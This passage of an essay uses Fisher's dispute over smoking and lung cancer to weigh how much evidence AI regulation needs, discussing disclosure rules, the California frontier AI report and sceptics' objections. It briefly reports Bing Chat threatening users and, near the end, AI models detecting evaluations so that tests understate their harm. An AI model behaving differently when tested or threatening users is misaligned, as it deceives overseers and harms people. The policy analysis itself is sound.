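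If the probability of harm is 0.3, a warning that costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 10 passes its threshold of 0.1, with an expected benefit of 3. A ban that costs 50 and would avert a loss of 100 fails its threshold of 0.5, with an expected benefit of only 30. A person can therefore consistently support the warning and oppose the ban on the same evidence.

Under this rule, Fisher's demand for near-certainty makes sense only if a warning does almost as much harm as it could prevent. Rough figures suggest that it doesn't. Among the British doctors, Hill gives yearly lung cancer death rates of 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers and 2.27 for men who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day. Suppose a warning reaches a million of these heavy smokers, 50,000 of them quit, and their risk eventually falls to that of non-smokers. If smoking is the cause, the warning prevents about 110 lung cancer deaths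 a year. If the probability that smoking is the cause is only 0.3, the expected number is 33, before counting any other disease. Fisher would have had to argue that the fear caused by the warning was worse than that, and he never attempted the comparison.

The rule does not determine p, and people who disagreed about causation would also have disagreed about p. But if the threshold is 0.1, a sceptic who puts the probability at 0.2 and a believer who puts it at 0.9 should both favour a warning. Waiting can make sense if better evidence is coming soon and the measure is hard to undo. But a government can withdraw a mistaken warning, and delaying one for years risks cancers that nobody can undo.

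### When a warning became worthwhile

There is a good argument that the probability had passed this low threshold by the early 1950s. Doll and Hill's 1950 study and an American one by Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham had independently reached similar conclusions. Doll and Hill published a second, larger report in December 1952. As Berridge recounts, the British government then sent the evidence to a panel under its chief actuary, with a critical report by the statistician of Imperial Tobacco, the main British manufacturer. In November 1953 the panel found a "strong presumption" that the link was causal. The health ministry's cancer advisers accepted this and recommended warning young people.

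A strong presumption surely means a probability above one half. The burdens Fisher described were also lightest for young people, since most of them had no habit to break. But the minister of health, Iain Macleod, who chain-smoked through the press conference, told Parliament in February 1954 that the connection was not a simple one. He called for more research and promised no further action.

Some of the reasons for holding back at the time were better than others. The evidence was still thin in places. No cohort study had reported by the end of 1953, the panel itself was very cautious about Doll and Hill's estimates of death rates, and the chief medical officer wanted evidence that was not "purely statistical". The physician Guy Scadding pointed out on television that smoking could not explain why town dwellers had more lung cancer than country people. He was right, but he also suggested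 that smoking and dirty air might reinforce each other, in which case quitting would still help.

Others worried about the effects of a warning. One member of Parliament said that the fear of cancer could be worse than the disease, which is Fisher's point about distress and belongs in C. The Treasury worried about money, because tobacco duty had supplied 16% of central government revenue in 1950. Harold Macmillan, then chancellor, wrote in his diary in 1956 that if people really believed smoking would give them lung cancer, "it's the end of the Budget". This worry helps to explain why ministers said so little. Most of the lost revenue would not have been a loss to the country as a whole, because smokers who quit would have kept the money they had been paying in tax.

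Hindsight may make the choice look easier than it was, and Berridge warns against telling the story as one of heroes and villains. Historians still disagree about when the scientific question was settled. Colin Talley and two colleagues argue that a legitimate controversy lasted until the 1964 report, while Allan Brandt has testified in court that American scientists had reached a consensus by the mid-1950s. Talley has worked for the tobacco industry's law firms, and Brandt has been a witness against the industry. They disagree about when the link was proved, but warning the public did not require proof.

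Whether a public warning was justified in 1950 is debatable, since it would have relied heavily on interviews with hospital patients. By the end of 1953, the case for warning the young was strong. The ministry first unambiguously supported Doll and Hill's conclusions on 27 June 1957, nine days before Fisher's first letter appeared.

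## How the case is used in arguments about AI risk

Few writers on AI risk mention Fisher by name. On AI risk forums, he comes up mainly in lessons on causal inference, as the statistician who suspected that smoking and lung cancer had a hidden common cause. This point is about statistics and has no implications for AI. Writers usually draw lessons for AI policy from the researchers Fisher attacked or from the tobacco industry, which he advised.

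Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, draws on the researchers' side of the case. Doll and Hill linked smoking to lung cancer decades before biologists worked out the molecular details, so regulators might likewise find out where AI goes wrong without understanding what happens inside a model. Tempest-Walters proposes recording exchanges between professionals and AI systems in a standard form, with a second AI model scoring each answer against the evidence and the institution's own rules. After thousands of records, a hospital might learn that one kind of cancer recommendation usually breaks its policy. This is a sensible use of the precedent because such errors happen often enough to count, but the method can't do much about a catastrophe that has never happened.

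Since at least 2018, some writers on AI have worried that companies might use doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, as cigarette firms used doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. They distinguished intellectual scepticism, which tries to understand a question better, from politicised scepticism, which serves another aim, such as avoiding regulation. At the time they saw only hints of the politicised kind. The distinction is hard to apply to a real person such as Fisher, who could believe everything he wrote and still be useful to the tobacco industry. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, drew broader parallels with other kinds of scientific scepticism.

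### The argument against waiting for proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, make the fullest use of the tobacco comparison, though they don't name Fisher. They argue that a government that waits for evidence before it regulates may never get it, because the companies have much of the evidence and don't have to share it.

They also think the existing evidence is biased. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI system for browsing the web that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers could not learn from it. Some harms are harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model to stop insulting a group of people, while subtler prejudices remain. A record of safety can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew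 nine times before it exploded. And much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

To show how familiar the demand for proof is, Casper and colleagues print three statements without their sources and invite readers to guess who made them. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Members of Congress complained in 2024 that a California AI bill put "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". The third statement comes from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The statements sound alike, but people use the same words in good and bad arguments. The doctor was wrong because the Surgeon General's committee had published its verdict the year before.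 His advice might have been good if there had been little evidence of danger.

Their case for regulating under uncertainty is stronger. It depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may build or deploy, and process regulation, which covers how they work and what they must document or disclose. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they say "the exact opposite applies" to process regulation, because it produces the missing information.

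The earlier example of a ban that costs 50 units and would avert a loss of 100 shows why. If there is a 30% chance that a type of AI system is dangerous, the ban isn't worth its cost on present evidence. Suppose a disclosure rule costs 2 and would reveal for certain whether the system is dangerous. In the 30% of cases where it is, the government imposes the ban for a net gain of 50, so the rule brings an expected gain of 15 for a cost of 2. If the government already knew the answer, the rule would be worth nothing. If the disclosures exposed only half of the dangerous systems, the expected gain would fall to 7.5, and if they exposed none, it would be zero.

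Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures of this kind, including registering advanced models with the government, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, while Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one. They give a further reason to make documentation compulsory. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opponent could use the document in court, so without a requirement some of the evidence may never exist.

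They reply to the objection that the rules would burden developers by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. This reply is more convincing for large companies than for small ones. Others fear that disclosure would lead to stricter rules later. It might, but only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were needed, and it would be odd to defend evidence-based policy while keeping evidence from them.

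### What California took from the tobacco case

The bill those members of Congress opposed was SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and asked three academic leaders for a report. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts simulations, predictions and historical cases as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened.

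Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco as one of their historical cases. Internal documents show that tobacco companies stressed uncertainty in public when their own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful. When Congress required a warning on packets, the companies lobbied for a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous", and opposed a bill in South Dakota that would have added a skull and crossbones. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with the states, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that AI developers should have to disclose what they know about risks, and that independent experts should check it.

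They add that AI companies may not share the cigarette companies' motives, and their own examples support this. Unlike the cigarette companies, which kept their worst findings private, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published test results suggesting that their models were close to, or might have reached, dangerous levels of ability in areas such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

In one respect, though, the argument for disclosure is stronger for AI than it was for tobacco. Doll and Hill linked smoking to lung cancer using data from patients, doctors and death certificates, without needing a cigarette company's help. By contrast, developers of advanced AI know the most about what their models can do, and outsiders often depend on them for access.

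### The case for a high standard

Many of the people Casper and colleagues criticise do not ask for proof before every kind of action. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, asks that risks meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". This is close to Hill's view that more intrusive measures need stronger evidence. The article also supports a registry, testing and incident reports, though it doesn't say what regulators should do about them.

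Casper and colleagues object that the article's goals, such as a taxonomy of risks, are so vague that nobody could tell when researchers had met them. They also found that five of its authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had industry ties that the article did not list. Readers should have known about these ties, as they should have known about Fisher's consultancy, but such ties don't make an argument wrong.

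Bommasani's position has since become more definite. He was a lead writer of the California report, and four of his co-authors on the 2024 article also worked on it. The report recommends requiring companies to publish information even where the causal links to possible harms are not yet definitive. He and his critics now disagree little about process regulation.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set a harder condition in December 2024. He wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Marginal risk is a sound idea, and the California report adopts it. If a search engine already gives people the same dangerous instructions, a chatbot that repeats them adds little risk. Doll and Hill similarly compared smokers' death rates with those of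 non-smokers. But Casado's condition, taken literally, would also delay new disclosure rules, which are one of the better ways to find out the marginal risk.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They conclude that policymakers should not act on such estimates. If they are right, nobody can show whether the probability of harm is above or below the threshold for action. It would then be sensible to prefer measures that are worth taking across a wide range of probabilities, and cheap disclosure rules are more likely to qualify than bans.

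The same demand appears in disputes about present-day harms. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, dismissed action on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem", saying there was no "massive evidence" of such discrimination. Researchers can measure discrimination now, unlike a future catastrophe.

### How low the bar should be

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is worse than examining someone unnecessarily. Criminal courts err in the other direction, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases the burden of proof depends on which mistake does more harm.

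Price criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called warnings of human extinction "fearmongering", which is also how Priceonomics sums up Fisher's complaint about the campaign against cigarettes. Price argues that *Nature* needed to be nearly certain that the warnings were wrong to dismiss them, and could not have been when leading AI researchers disagreed. He doesn't claim that the warnings are correct.

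He uses commercial aviation to suggest a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-10-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, so the limit is not absurd. But no one can estimate the risk from AI anywhere near that precisely, and almost any frightening story could be more likely than one in 10 million.

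*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, makes this objection. It argues that much of the case for AI risk rests on stories and improvised models. Its author wrote in January 2026 that evidence should mean results that survive wide scrutiny and replication. In the discussion below the post, the author compares AI risk to creationism. A creationist can call the complexity of life "limited evidence" for a designer and then argue, like Pascal in his wager, that even a small chance of being right justifies acting. The author argues that without some minimum standard of evidence, people could demand money for anything.

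The objection has some historical support. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the population bomb and peak oil among the catastrophes that never came. It also includes a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. That example is less convincing because, by the piece's own figures, Covid-19 then killed 7 million people. The warning exaggerated the number, but preparing for a pandemic because of it would still have been worthwhile.

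One commenter on the forum post replies that doing nothing is also a decision, and that no one can call it evidence-based if there is no good evidence either way. This is true, but it doesn't answer the creationist. A better reply is that people can act on a small amount of evidence and still require it to be good. Another commenter mentions a way to discount uncertain estimates. Suppose the true benefits of different projects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates one project's benefit with a typical error of 10. The best guess is then the estimate divided by 1 + 10², or 101. If the typical error is 100, the divisor is 10,001. Making the error ten times as large therefore makes the divisor about a hundred times as large, so a huge claimed benefit with almost no evidence behind it can shrink to very little.

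Another problem with a made-up claim is that anyone can make up the opposite. If one stranger says that building AI will doom humanity and another says that failing to build it will, the two claims cancel out until someone gives a reason to believe one of them. People who worry about AI do give reasons, including test results. Critics can examine those reasons one by one, which is harder than calling the whole subject a Pascal's wager but is the only way to tell whether the claim deserves more weight than the creationist's.

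How much evidence is needed also depends on what people propose to do. Price's principle is about which risks to take seriously, but an expensive measure must also reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* accepts much of this in practice. It supports including hypothetical AI threats in general emergency planning, as Finland does for other threats, because such planning costs little, but it asks for more evidence before "drastic actions".

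### Where smoking and AI differ

In 1957 everyone agreed that thousands of people were dying of lung cancer, and the dispute was about why. Researchers could also measure how much more often smokers died of it. *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (2015) quotes a calculation that even Wynder and Graham's American study of 1950 implied a relative risk of nearly 7. An AI catastrophe has no death count or relative risk, so nobody can apply Cornfield's condition to it. Fisher's main mistake was to prefer the common-cause hypothesis to the obvious explanation of a very large measured effect. Someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe is not making that mistake, because there is no such effect to explain.

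Bommasani and colleagues answer that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. But physicists can predict this because they have a well-tested theory of fission. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025), who is himself deeply worried about superintelligence, suggests climate science as a closer comparison. Early in the twentieth century, Arrhenius and Ångström used different simple models and reached opposite conclusions about human-made warming. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen thinks that the study of superintelligence is still at the stage of simple models, and that experts disagree largely because they need different amounts of evidence to be convinced.

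By the middle of 1957 the main medical bodies that had studied smoking had reached similar conclusions, and Fisher was arguing against them. AI specialists, by contrast, disagree about how much emphasis to give the risk of extinction. In May 2023 leading figures in AI signed a statement that called reducing this risk "a global priority", as The Economist reports in *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* Other specialists reject that emphasis. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue that a focus on extinction may keep society from dealing with the harm AI does now. Two are university researchers and the third is a vice president at Google.

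*Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes further and suggests that an expert's prediction of an apocalypse may deserve no more weight than an eight-year-old's. That is too strong, since people who build and test AI systems know things about them that children don't. But treating today's sceptics as if they were rejecting settled science is unfair and may discourage useful criticism. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* describes policy discussions in which people who raise doubts apologise for sounding like sceptics.

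Another difference is that the cigarette companies played down the danger of their product, whereas the heads of several AI companies have publicly warned that theirs could be catastrophic. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) sees these warnings as a new way to reach the same goal. He argues that talk of future extinction makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small, and lets the companies present themselves as the only people able to control the technology. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, but none of them paused. He also reports that when Meta and YouTube were accused in court of designing addictive products, their experts still used the older argument that the evidence was too weak.

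The difference in behaviour is real, but Kayser-Bril's explanation of it is speculative. He gives no direct evidence that the executives planned to distract anyone, and warning that a product might kill everyone is a risky way to avoid regulation. A company might also refuse to pause alone because it expects its rivals to carry on. Nielsen thinks explanations from self-interest are too glib on both sides, and notes that some of the people most worried about AI have given up fortunes to work on safety. The executives' warnings don't fit the simple analogy in which industry denies the danger and independent scientists reveal it, but a subtler one could still hold. A company can be frank about distant dangers while evading questions about present ones, and it can promote sincere researchers whose views suit it, as the tobacco industry did.

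Finally, waiting improved the evidence about smoking. In 1950 researchers had interviews with hospital patients, and by 1964 they had seven cohort studies. Cigarettes changed fairly little over those years, and tumours did not behave differently when researchers studied them.

AI may not allow this kind of steady improvement. New models replace old ones within months, so results go out of date quickly. A model may also recognise a test, which makes its good behaviour there weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2025 that models can often detect an evaluation, which could lead testers to underestimate the harm the models would do in ordinary use.

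We can still learn something by waiting. Bommasani and colleagues report that between March and June 2025 alone, evidence grew that AI could help novices make dangerous weapons and that developers might lose control of it. But more of that evidence will come from tests whose results are hard to interpret, and a government that waits for a clear answer may get one only from an accident. This strengthens the case for process regulation but also exposes its main weakness, which is that companies can disclose every test result and still leave regulators unsure what the model will do outside the test.
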